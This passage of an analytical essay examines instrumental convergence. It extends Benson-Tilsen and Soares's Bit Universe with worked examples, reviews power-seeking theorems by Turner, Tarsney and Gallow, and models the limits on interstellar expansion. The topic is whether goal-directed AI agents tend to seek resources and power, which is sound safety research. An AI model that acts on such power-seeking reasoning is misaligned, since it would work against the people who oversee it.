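A small extension of the Bit Universe, not one of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own examples, shows how this comparison works. The home region has 12 bits, all at 0, and each 1 there is worth 1. The distant region has 20 bits, also at 0, but its weight is 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. All regions of the Bit Universe have the same number of places, so the home region also has 8 places that are X from the start. The distant region is locked, and opening it takes c units of energy. The agent starts with no energy and has as many steps as it needs, since a deadline could change the answer.

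If the agent stays at home, it must burn one bit for every bit it changes to a 1. Its best plan is to burn 6 bits and change the other 6, for a utility of 6.

To open the distant region, the agent has to use energy from home, since it has no other source. It burns c home bits, which become X permanently, and 12 − c remain. The distant region then supplies up to 20 units of energy, which is more than enough to change all the remaining home bits to 1. The agent's utility is 12 − c.

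| Opening cost c | Utility from staying home | Utility from opening, distant weight 0 | Utility from opening, distant weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 13 or more | 6 | not feasible | not feasible |

With a distant weight of 0, the agent opens the distant region if doing so takes less than 6 units of energy. At exactly 6, opening it and staying at home are both optimal. From 7 to 12, the agent could open it but does better to stay at home. Above 12, the agent can't open it, because the home region contains only 12 units.

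A net gain in energy is therefore not enough to make opening the region worthwhile. If opening it takes 7 units, the agent could collect 20, yet it declines because the 7 units come from bits it could have used at home. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write in their discussion that an agent without preferences about a region will strip it whenever doing so yields net resources. That is true when the agent spends resources it doesn't otherwise need, but not here. A bigger distant region wouldn't change the agent's decision, because even with 20 million distant bits it would still have only 12 − c home bits left to change.

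Whether the agent opens the distant region also depends on how much energy it starts with. If it starts with 6 units, it can reach 9 without leaving home, by using them to change 6 bits and then burning 3 of the remaining bits to change the other 3. It can also use its stock for the first 6 units of energy needed to open the region. It now opens the region if doing so takes up to 8 units, and is indifferent between the plans at 9. An agent that starts with 12 units can immediately fill the home region with 1s, so it gains nothing from opening the distant region, even if opening it takes no energy.

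The last column shows what happens if the agent values 1s in the distant region as much as those at home. After paying the cost c, it has 32 − c bits across the two regions and can turn half of them into 1s. Even at a cost of 12, which leaves only disorder at home, it gets 10 ones in the distant region, compared with 6 if it stays, so it opens the region whenever it can. Opening the region can be worthwhile even if the agent values distant 1s much less. At a cost of 8, it can have 4 ones at home and 8 far away, so it opens the region if a distant 1 is worth more than a quarter of a home 1. At a cost of 12, a distant 1 has to be worth more than 0.6 of a home 1.

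### The same regions with shipping

Now suppose the agent has to ship energy home from the distant region, and only a quarter of it arrives. The 20 distant bits then supply 5 units at home. If opening the region uses up 3 home bits, the agent has 9 left. It changes 5 of them with the imported energy, then burns 2 of the other 4 to change the last 2, for a utility of 7. If opening the region uses up 4 or 5 home bits, the same method gives 6, no better than staying at home, and if it uses up 6, the method gives only 5. An agent that is indifferent to the distant region now opens it only if doing so uses up 3 home bits or fewer.

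If a distant 1 is worth as much as a home 1, shipping losses make no difference. The agent can burn half of the distant bits to change the other half, which gives 10 ones. It can then do the same with whatever is left at home. The result matches the last column of the table at every cost, even if nothing can be shipped home. So high shipping losses protect a distant region from an agent that only wants its fuel, but not from one that wants to rearrange it.

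### Do most goals give an agent a reason to pay?

The example fixes the agent's goal, but the instrumental convergence thesis is about agents with many different goals. To address this, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask for what share of possible goals an action is optimal. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each state it visits. The agent's action determines the probabilities of the next state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count.

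Turner and colleagues' argument relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left to a single state and stay there, or go right and then choose between two states to stay in. For every reward function that makes the left state best, swapping that state's reward with the reward of one right-hand state gives a reward function that makes going right best. So going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left. If the three states are equally likely to have the highest reward, a patient agent goes right two times out of three. They prove a general version for any environment in which the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other.

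They measure the agent's power in a state s by how well it can do from there on average, across many reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the greatest discounted total reward the agent can obtain from s onwards, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and can't affect it, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

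The tendency depends on how much the agent values later rewards. At a discount rate of zero, it considers only the reward in the next state, and left and right are equally likely to be optimal in Turner and colleagues' example. Such an agent would gather fuel before a journey only if it valued gathering fuel for its own sake.

The 2019 result guarantees that at least half of the permutations of any reward function favor the larger set of options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises this minimum to three-quarters in an example where the alternative is an inescapable terminal state. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the argument to decision procedures that aren't optimal but can be steered towards different outcomes by changing their parameters.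 The share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

The same kind of counting gives a striking result in the 12-bit example. Take an opening cost of 8, at which an agent that wants only 1s at home declines to pay. If the agent stays at home, each of the 12 home places ends as 0, 1 or X, so it can reach no more than 3¹² = 531,441 different end states. If it opens the distant region, it can choose the 8 home bits to burn in 495 ways and then burn any selection of the 20 distant bits. That alone gives 495 × 2²⁰ end states, or about 519 million. If every ranking of the end states is equally likely, the agent's favorite lies on the far side of the lock more than 99.8 percent of the time. (This count lets the agent care about combinations of home and distant states, which additive utility excludes.)

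The two answers differ because a random ranking is almost never indifferent between two patterns of distant bits. But a designer could easily build an agent that is indifferent to the distant region by giving it a goal that concerns only the home region. How much we can learn about real agents from these counts therefore depends on whether the agents' goals resemble random rankings of detailed outcomes.

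For the same reason, no theorem about a toy model can prove the instrumental convergence thesis, which is a claim about agents in the real world. A theorem shows that something we might reasonably call instrumental convergence happens in one model. We must separately ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how closely the model resembles reality. In the 12-bit example, raising the opening cost from 5 to 7 reverses the agent's choice. Someone can accept all this and still expect convergence to occur in a wide range of models and to matter in practice.

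### All-purpose resources and risky expeditions

Tarsney wants results that don't depend on regions or on rewards collected over time. His agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events, and each plan gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. The agent's goals are random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values, and any pattern of values is possible except indifference between all outcomes.

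If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first. The agent may not strictly prefer the larger set, since the extra lotteries might be useless to it. But if the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, because it can get slightly more of whatever it wants. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might expand an agent's options in this way, though he concedes that supposing they help with every goal takes a lot of idealization. A prerequisite for space travel is usually more specialized than energy. A rocket engine, for example, helps only an agent that can achieve more of what it wants somewhere else.

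An agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will also give up some utility or take some risk to reach it. Suppose staying at home gives an expected utility of 0.6, a successful expedition gives 0.8, and a failed one gives 0. If the expedition fails with probability p, its expected utility is 0.8(1 − p), so the agent goes if p is below 25 percent. The Regional Allocation Model has no chance events, so it can't represent this calculation directly.

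Most real choices close off some options while opening others, and the ranking by power often fails for such choices. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also reliably predict which one a random agent is more likely to prefer. His proof compares two positions, each with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

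An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster prefers to rule the disaster out, which gives it a utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes prefers to raise its probability, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We would need to know something about the agents' goals to say which position they are more likely to choose. The same difficulty can arise when an agent burns resources at home to make an expedition possible, since it gives up some kinds of control to gain others.

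### Having more options and paying for them

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow finds weaker tendencies. He also assumes that an agent's desires are random, and he shows that an agent making a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. With more acts, or a sequence of choices, he finds that the agent tends to avoid leaving things to chance, to preserve its own desires, and to choose acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, developing technology or staying alive.

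Two of these biases conflict when an agent considers an expedition. Opening a region gives the agent more choices later, which favors going. But if the agent doesn't know what it will find, going also leaves more to chance, which favors staying. Gallow measures this as the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of an act's possible outcomes. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over several outcomes, so it tends to be middling and is less often the highest when there are three or more acts. The effect can be small. In one of his illustrations, the three acts have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

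Gallow also allows desires about the act itself. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to gather resources, even if they would help later. In the Regional Allocation Model, utility depends only on how the regions end up, so the model excludes such desires unless the modeller adds them to a region's state.

His main objection is that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Having a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar distinction. Even having more options can be a disadvantage, since they take longer to consider and may make others resentful. The perfect planner in the Regional Allocation Model avoids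 the first problem because deliberation takes it no time or effort.

Extra options can't lower the best value such a planner can attain if they are free, but they can if they have a cost, because meeting it removes some of the options the planner had before. In the 12-bit example with an opening cost of 7, an agent that finds the distant region already open can reach a utility of 12, compared with 6 if it stays at home. An agent that has to open the region itself ends with only 5.

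## How much do resource requirements slow expansion?

In the 12-bit example, opening the distant region used up energy, but the time it took didn't matter because the agent had as many steps as it needed. Time doesn't matter in the Regional Allocation Model in general either, because only the last state counts and the agent chooses when to stop. A plan that takes a million steps scores as well as one that takes ten if both end in the same state. For delay to matter, a modeller has to add something that makes late results worth less or harder to get, such as a deadline, a discount on later results, decaying regions or rivals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include none of these in the Bit Universe, so the small calculations that follow extend their rules.

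### Deadlines, discounts, decay and rivals

In the example with 12 home bits, 20 distant bits that the agent values only as fuel, and an opening cost of 5, an agent with unlimited time ends with 6 ones if it stays at home and 7 if it opens the distant region.

In each step in the Bit Universe, the agent can burn one bit and change one bit in each region, and it can use the energy from a burned bit from the next step onwards. An agent that stays at home burns a bit in each of steps 1 to 6 and changes a bit in each of steps 2 to 7. An agent that wants 7 ones burns home bits in steps 1 to 5, opens the distant region in step 6 and burns its first distant bit in step 7. It makes its first 1 in step 8 and its seventh in step 14.

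| Steps available | Ones from staying home | Ones from burning 5 home bits and opening |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 13 | 6 | 6 |
| 14 | 6 | 7 |

No schedule produces 7 ones sooner. The agent can't burn more than 5 home bits and still have 7 left, and it needs all the energy from those 5 for the lock. So with a deadline of 13 steps or fewer, the agent gains nothing by opening the region. A larger distant region wouldn't help either, because the agent can change only one home bit per step.

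Discounting has a similar effect without a fixed cut-off. Suppose the agent multiplies the utility of the last state by γ for every step it has taken. Staying at home is then worth 6γ⁷ and opening is worth 7γ¹⁴, so opening is better only if γ⁷ is greater than 6/7, which means γ must be above about 0.978. An agent that discounts by 3 percent per step (γ = 0.97) therefore stays at home.

A project that multiplies the final result by g but delays it by d steps is worthwhile only if gγᵈ > 1. At a discount of 1 percent per step (γ = 0.99), a project that doubles the result can take at most 68 extra steps. If a step is a year, an expedition that takes 1,000 years must achieve more than 23,000 times as much as the agent could achieve immediately.

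Regions can also decay while the agent prepares. If one distant bit turns to X at the end of every step, 14 are left when the agent starts burning in step 7. It can burn 7 of them before the rest are gone, which gives it exactly enough energy to make 7 ones. If two bits decay per step, the agent gets only 3 units of energy, so it does better to stay home, where it can make 5 ones.

A rival that empties the distant region at the end of step 9 has the same effect, since the agent again has time to burn only 3 bits. But this assumes the rival follows a fixed schedule. A real rival might hurry when it sees the agent preparing, which the Regional Allocation Model can't represent.

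### Building up a stock

How long an agent takes to meet a requirement depends on whether it can make everything it needs in growing quantities. In the two-process economy described earlier, machines and energy both grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. An agent that starts with 2 of each has more than a million machines after 33 steps. Starting with 20 of each saves only 6 steps, and aiming for two million machines adds only 2.

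Suppose that building a machine also occupies a controller for one step, and that the agent has 100 controllers and no way to make more. Growth continues as before for about a dozen steps, until the agent has enough machines to use every controller. After that it can add only 100 machines per step, so it takes about 10,000 steps to reach a million machines and about 20,000 to reach two million. A tenfold larger starting stock still saves only about 6 steps, whereas doubling the number of controllers halves the time.

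The example assumes that each controller can be reused after a step. If each controller had to stay inside the new machine, the agent could never own more than 102 machines, so the requirement would end growth instead of slowing it.

An agent that can make controllers slowly does much better than one that can't make them at all. If the number of controllers grows by 1 percent per step, the agent reaches a million machines in about 460 steps. Its stock of machines eventually grows at about the same rate, however productive the rest of its economy is. To estimate delay, a modeller therefore has to find the part whose supply grows most slowly, even if the agent needs little of it.

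An agent that discounts future utility must also decide when to stop building. Suppose its utility is proportional to its final stock, which grows by a factor of 1.5 each step. If its discount factor γ is 0.9, another step multiplies its discounted utility by 1.35, so it keeps building. It would prefer to stop immediately only if γ were below 2/3.

Time spent building can also shorten the expansion that follows. Suppose one ship leaves immediately at 10 percent of the speed of light, and another prepares for 1,000 years and then leaves at 50 percent. The second overtakes the first 1,250 years after the first departure, 125 light years from the start. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) examines this kind of investment and finds it effective to expand slowly nearby first, to gain the resources for fast expansion over long distances.

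### Chains of prerequisites

Most expeditions have several prerequisites, and the delay depends on whether an agent can work on them at the same time. Suppose it needs an engine, which takes 4 steps to make, a hull, which takes 3, and fuel, which takes 6. It is ready after 6 steps if it can make all three at once, but after 13 if it needs the engine to make the hull and the hull to make the fuel.

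Real requirements usually combine the two patterns. If the agent can make all three items side by side but needs 5 steps to build a refinery before it can make fuel, the fuel takes 11 steps in total, and so does the expedition. Making the engine twice as fast would save no time, because the fuel would still take 11 steps. The delay equals the length of the longest chain, which project planners call the critical path.

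Three prerequisites that each use 10 units of energy use 30 in total, whether the agent meets them at the same time or one after another. Working on them at the same time also requires separate equipment. An agent with only one workshop would need 18 steps to make the engine, hull, refinery and fuel one after another.

### A delay at every stop

A resource requirement slows expansion more if an agent must meet it at each place it settles than if it must meet it only once. A journey of 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, takes 10 million years at 1 percent of the speed of light. Spending 10,000 years developing the ship first adds 0.1 percent to that time. If the agent instead crosses the galaxy in hops of 10 light years and spends 10,000 years building new ships at every stop, it stops about 10,000 times, and the building adds 100 million years.

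Astronomers have studied such repeated delays because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations if they are common. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) models settlers who send probes to nearby stars, where new settlements build and launch more probes. It calculates the speed of the expansion front, the moving boundary between settled and unsettled regions.

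Let d be the length of a hop, v the speed of a probe and T the time a settlement needs to build the next probe. A probe takes d/v years to arrive, and the next one leaves T years later. The front therefore advances d light years every d/v + T years, and its speed is

d / (d/v + T) = v / (1 + τ), where τ = T / (d/v)

The number τ is the ratio of build time to travel time. If building takes as long as travelling, the front moves at half the speed of the probes. This formula assumes evenly spaced stars and a suitable target always within range. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also give a version in which each target is a random star within the probe's range:

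front speed / v = 1 + 3τ³ ln(τ / (τ + 1)) + 3τ² − (3/2)τ

Random targets slow the front because the average trip is only three-quarters of the maximum range, while the build time stays the same. For a range of 10 light years and a probe speed of 1 percent of the speed of light, a full-length trip takes 1,000 years, and the two formulas give:

| Build time | τ | Front speed with even spacing | Front speed with random targets |
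|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.1 | 91% of probe speed | 87% |
| 1,000 years | 1 | 50% | 42% |
| 10,000 years | 10 | 9% | 7% |

To test their analysis, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated boxes containing 10,000 settleable systems whose stars move. Each settled system aimed its next probe at the unsettled system it could reach soonest. The measured front speeds agreed reasonably well with the analytic model, but the simulations covered only values of τ from 0.1 to 1, so the row for 10,000 years is an extrapolation.

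Faster probes speed up expansion less when settlements need time to build. With hops of 10 light years and a build time of 100 years, raising the probe speed from 1 to 10 percent of the speed of light makes the expansion front only 5.5 times faster. Even with instant travel, the front couldn't advance more than one hop per build time. For the same hops, a build time of 10,000 years therefore limits the front to 0.1 percent of the speed of light. Longer hops raise this limit because the agent stops less often.

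The motion of the stars also limits how much the time spent building probes can slow the front. Stars near the Sun move relative to one another at about 30 kilometres per second, and the fastest move at about 100, carrying any settlements with them. At about 100 kilometres per second, a settled star would cross the galaxy in about 300 million years, which Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues treat as an upper limit on the crossing time regardless of the probes' speed or range. In the example with a build time of 10,000 years, the probes advance the front at about 270 kilometres per second, faster than the stars would carry it. With a build time of 100,000 years, the probes would advance it at only 30 kilometres per second, and the fastest stars would carry it forward faster.

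A settlement front can cross the galaxy without every star behind it being settled. But one settlement grows to 100 billion in only about 36 doublings, so filling the galaxy would take 10 billion years only if each doubling took more than about 270 million years.

### Longer hops and waiting for permission

The mathematician Martin Barlow reached the same front-speed formula without considering random targets. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, proposes probes that travel at 1 percent of the speed of light in hops of up to 100 light years and take 1,000 years to build a factory and send out new probes. A 100-light-year hop takes 10,000 years, so τ is 0.1 and the front moves at 10/11 of the probe speed. With the same build time and 10-light-year hops, the front would move at half the probe speed.

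At this speed, the probes explore the galaxy in about 10 million years. Barlow contrasts this with an earlier estimate of about 100 million years for probes that move ten times as fast but can't copy themselves. Building a factory at every stop slows each line of probes, but it greatly increases the number of probes at work. For the same reason, a settlement may benefit from building a larger factory before it starts making probes.

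Barlow's plan also includes a wait that grows with distance. When a probe finds a planet with complex life, it reports to Earth and waits for instructions. A reply takes at least 2,000 years at a distance of 1,000 light years, and at least 100,000 years at 50,000 light years. He suggests that the probe could either build its factory while it waits or do nothing until the reply arrives. If building takes 1,000 years, the stop at 1,000 light years lasts about 2,000 years in the first case and 3,000 in the second. The rule has little effect on the front if such planets are rare. If every stop needed permission from Earth, the front would keep slowing as it advanced.

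### Waiting for a population to grow

Human settlements might need a large population as well as a finished ship before they can send out settlers. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe a 1978 simulation by Eric Jones in which only planets or star systems with large populations sent out settlers. The settlement front moved at 6 percent of the speed of the ships. In the simple formula, a front that slow would require each stop to last almost 16 times as long as the voyage before it.

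Waiting for a settlement's population to grow can cause very long stops between voyages. Suppose 1,000 people found a settlement that sends out ships only once it has a billion inhabitants. At a growth rate of 1 percent a year, reaching a billion takes about 1,400 years. At 0.01 percent, it takes about 138,000 years. If each voyage takes 1,000 years, the frontier of settlement advances at about 42 percent of ship speed in the first case and 0.7 percent in the second.

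William Newman and Carl Sagan used this sensitivity to growth in a 1981 reply to Jones. They reproduced his result but argued that a civilization must keep its population growth low to last long. With low enough growth, filling the galaxy could take nearly as long as the galaxy has existed, or longer. They also expected any civilization to stop colonizing eventually, and found that we shouldn't expect settlers to have reached Earth if the colonizing phase lasted less than 3 million years.

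Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues object that sending people to other stars would hardly relieve crowding at home, so population pressure is a doubtful motive for settlement. They add that an explanation based on low growth must apply to every settlement, since a single faster-growing branch could carry the front forward. They also point out that Newman and Sagan treated the stars as fixed, which leaves out the stellar drift that would spread settlements even if ships left very rarely. Jones's 6 percent therefore applies to one motive for sending ships, and we can't infer from it how long a machine would need to stop if it needed a factory but no population.

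### Arriving first and using the matter later

A resource requirement can also delay the use of a region without delaying travel to the next one. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) models civilizations that spread between galaxies. Their probes collect matter on the way, copy themselves and keep moving outwards. At intervals they release other probes, which slow down, multiply and prepare the local matter for use. This preparation takes a fixed time T, while the leading probes continue at full speed.

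In the default case, the probes travel at half the speed of light and T is 100 million years. Ignoring the expansion of space, the region in use follows 50 million light years behind the leading probes and expands at the same speed. If the probes instead had to wait 100 million years at stops one million light years apart, they would wait 50 times as long as the 2 million years they spend on each trip, and the front would move at 2 percent of probe speed.

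Olson keeps T constant because he assumes that every preparing probe deals with the same volume of space. He also assumes that the leading probes can gather enough matter in flight, or stop only briefly compared with their travel time. The delay would slow the front if making new probes required the factories that arrive later.

When civilizations compete, a delay in using matter can lose them territory even if it doesn't slow their expansion front. This is because, in Olson's equations, a civilization gains matter when it starts using it, not when its first probe passes. He compares a strategy that travels at 50 percent of the speed of light and takes 10 million years to start using matter with one that travels at 52 percent and takes 100 million. Without obstacles or cosmic expansion, the faster strategy would be using the larger region after about 2.35 billion years. In his simulation,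 the faster strategy gains more volume on average for civilizations that appear early, when there is plenty of empty space. Civilizations that appear late do better with the shorter delay, because their neighbours stop them before the extra speed can make up for the slower start.

Starting early matters far more than this small difference in speed. In Olson's default scenario, a very early civilization can expect several hundred times the volume of one that appears today. He chose the scenario for its convenient timescales and doesn't claim it is the most probable. Sandberg finds that when two groups of the same species race and each can see the other's resources, the group with more completely shuts out the other. So an agent with rivals has reason both to leave early and to build up its resources before leaving.

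### How fast is the reachable universe shrinking?

Even without rivals, an agent that waits long enough loses access to distant galaxies. The expansion of space is accelerating, so these galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything leaving here to reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the region we could still influence the affectable universe. He puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years and says it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

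The radius of the reachable region, measured on today's scale, is about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year per year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the fraction lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly 1 part in 5 billion. This is about three galaxies a year. Ord estimates that an agent that waits a million years before setting out loses about 0.02 percent of the galaxies it could have reached. The loss grows almost in proportion to the delay at first, reaching about 2 percent after 100 million years and 20 percent after a billion, and is about 80 percent after 10 billion years.

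After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach. The proportions are similar for any travel speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light, although slower travellers can initially reach far fewer galaxies.

For an agent that cares about the share of the universe it eventually reaches, the losses from delay are small enough to justify a lot of preparation. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the ships, or the chance of surviving to launch them, by even 1 part in 5 billion. Speed is especially valuable because the reachable volume grows with the cube of speed. Ships that are 1 percent faster can reach about 3 percent more galaxies, enough to make up for roughly 150 million years of delay.

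Repeated delays are much harder to make up for than a single delay before departure. If every stop lasts a tenth as long as the voyage before it, the front moves at 91 percent of ship speed and can reach only about 75 percent of the volume it could reach without stops. On Ord's figures, the agent would lose less by waiting a billion years before departure and then travelling without stops. For a hop of one million light years at half the speed of light, a stop of a tenth of the voyage would last 200,000 years. A 10,000-year stop would lower the front's speed by only 0.5 percent on that hop, but would greatly slow a front moving between neighbouring stars.

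All these figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space continues to accelerate. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that the limits would need a new analysis if the acceleration doesn't last.

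## When do resource requirements stop expansion altogether?

In the 12-bit example, an agent that starts without energy can't open the distant region if opening it takes 13 units of energy, because its home region yields only 12. If opening it takes 7 units, the agent could do so but does better to stay at home. If opening it requires a unit of metal instead of energy, the region stays shut however many bits the agent burns, because no action in the Bit Universe makes metal.

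In all three cases the agent stays at home, but different changes would lead it to leave. If leaving requires 7 units of energy, the agent would leave if it valued 1s in the distant region. If leaving requires 13, it needs more energy, whatever it values. If the lock requires metal, more energy won't help, and the agent needs either a unit of metal or a technology for making one.

### Which resources can the agent make?

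The attainable set contains every resource that an agent can produce from its starting resources by using the available technologies repeatedly. If every technology returns its inputs, a modeller can find this set with a short procedure:

1. Start with the resources the agent holds.
2. Add the outputs of every technology whose inputs are all in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

Every round except the last adds at least one resource, so a model with 200 resources needs at most 201 rounds. The modeller can check the technologies in any order, because a new resource never makes a technology unavailable. A technology without inputs, such as digging up coal with bare hands, adds its output in the first round.

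Suppose a ship would open the distant region, and the agent's world contains three technologies:

| Technology | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Smelting | ore, energy, smelter | metal |
| Building a smelter | metal, energy | smelter |
| Building a ship | metal, energy, smelter | ship |

For now, all the inputs come back. That is a reasonable simplification for ore and energy if the agent has a mine and a solar panel that never run out. The procedure then gives these results:

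| The agent starts with | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds | Can it build a ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ore, energy | nothing | – | no |
| ore, energy, smelter | metal | ship | yes |
| ore, energy, metal | smelter | ship | yes |

An agent with only ore and energy can never leave, because it needs a smelter to make metal and metal to make a smelter. Adding any amount of ore wouldn't break this circular dependency, but adding one smelter or one piece of metal would.

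Theorists of Petri nets call a group of resources like {smelter, metal} a siphon. Every technology that makes a member of the group also requires a member of the group, so if the agent has none of them, it never will. The resources outside an attainable set always form a siphon. A modeller can therefore check a claim of confinement by confirming that each technology that makes an unattainable resource also requires an unattainable resource.

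### What changes when inputs run out?

If technologies use up their inputs, the procedure can include resources that the agent can't make. Suppose an agent has one unit of metal and no way to get more. It can turn the metal into an engine or a hull, and a ship requires both. The procedure adds the engine and the hull in the first round and the ship in the second, but the agent can never build the ship.

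The agent still can't obtain a resource outside the attainable set, because using up inputs only removes possibilities. But it may then also be unable to make a resource that is in the set, or to make enough of it. In the 12-bit example, energy is in the attainable set whether the lock requires 5 units or 5,000.

The order of the agent's actions also starts to matter. An agent with one unit of metal and plenty of ore and energy can turn the metal into a smelter and then make as much metal as it needs. If it makes a hull first, it is left with neither metal nor a smelter and is confined from then on.

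A modeller can show that a quantity is unreachable by finding a weighted total that no technology increases, much as von Neumann's prices limit growth. In the 12-bit example, let each unit of energy and each unburned home bit count as 1. Burning a bit replaces it with one unit of energy, and changing a bit uses up one unit of energy. The total starts at 12 and can't rise while the distant region is shut, so the agent can't collect 13 units.

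This check can also fail to detect confinement because it considers only net changes, which don't show the need for a smelter, as in the Petri net. The attainable-set procedure accounts for that need, so it makes sense to use both. Both miss some forms of confinement, because these depend on the exact order and timing of the agent's actions.

### How hard is the exact question?

An exact answer must account for quantities, order and the states of the regions together. Computer scientists classify such problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

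In propositional planning, every fact about the world is either true or false, and each action requires some facts and changes others. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the description. Solving them can still take a very long time. Forty facts allow about a trillion situations, and the computer may have to go through a large share of them, even though it needs only 40 bits to record each one. If no action ever makes a required fact false, the problem becomes easy and the attainable-set procedure solves it.

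In a vector addition system, the list of counters described earlier, stocks have no upper limit. Deciding whether the agent can obtain at least a target stock, such as ten units of metal and three machines, is called the coverability problem. Richard Lipton's lower bound of 1976 and Charles Rackoff's algorithm of 1978 together show that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

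Deciding whether the agent can end with exactly the target stock and nothing else is far harder. In 2021, Jérôme Leroux and, independently, Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski completed the proof that exact reachability is Ackermann-complete. The time needed to solve problems in this class can grow like the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. Covering is usually the relevant question, though, because an agent that wants a ship can have metal left over.

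The Regional Allocation Model corresponds to propositional planning. All its sets are finite, the agent either holds a numbered resource or doesn't, and a few true-or-false facts can describe each region's state. A computer can search for a strategy while storing only the current states, the current pool and a count of steps. Conversely, a modeller can turn any planning problem into a region with two resources for each fact, one that represents "true" and one that represents "false". Deciding whether a feasible strategy reaches a given state is therefore PSPACE-complete, provided that the modeller describes the technologies with short rules like the one for smelting. (Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't discuss complexity, so this is an inference from their definitions.)

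A modeller could instead list every possible situation and search the resulting map. The search is quick relative to the size of the map, but twenty regions with ten states each and forty resources already give about 10³² situations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a related difficulty in showing that an agent will leave alone a region it doesn't care about. At the least, someone would have to check every partial strategy in that region and show that none is a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal strategy.

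These results concern the worst case. Many models, including the smelter example, are easy to analyse, and a modeller who finds a siphon or a suitable set of weights doesn't need to search.

### How many destinations are within range?

An agent can have everything it needs for a journey and still be confined because no suitable destination is close enough. The attainable-set procedure also works here, with star systems in place of resources. It starts with the home system and repeatedly adds every settleable system within range of one already in the set, until there are none left to add.

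The settlement model of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, which gave the front speeds above, includes this kind of confinement. Let ρ be the density of star systems, f the fraction of them that are settleable, and d the range of a probe. Their normalized density is

η = fρd³

The quantity η = fρd³ is a rough measure of how many settleable systems lie within range, where f is the fraction of systems that are settleable, ρ is the density of systems, and d is the distance a probe can travel. If systems are scattered randomly, the exact expected number is fρ times the volume of a sphere of radius d, or about 4.19η. Near the Sun, ρ is about 0.0023 per cubic light year. If every system is settleable and probes can travel 10 light years, η is 2.3 and a system has, on average, between nine and ten others within range.

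If stars lay along a line, a single gap wider than the probes' range would stop expansion. In three dimensions, probes can go around a gap, so expansion stops only when such gaps surround the settled region on all sides. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tested this by placing up to 10,000 points at random in a box, linking those within range of each other and measuring the separate clusters. At η = 0.17, where the average distance to the nearest neighbour equals the probes' range, probes from one system could reach only a handful of others, however many hops they made. At η of about 0.88, where each system has an average of about 3.7 settleable systems within range, nearly all the systems were connected.

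Even at this density, about 1 system in 40 has no neighbour within range, so an agent that starts in one of these systems could be confined to it. At η = 0.17, about half of all systems are this isolated.

The range a probe needs for nearly full connection depends on how many systems are settleable:

| Settleable share of systems | Expected number within 10 light years | Range needed for η = 0.88 |
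|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.6 | 7 light years |
| 10% | 0.96 | 16 light years |
| 1% | 0.096 | 34 light years |
| 0.1% | 0.0096 | 73 light years |

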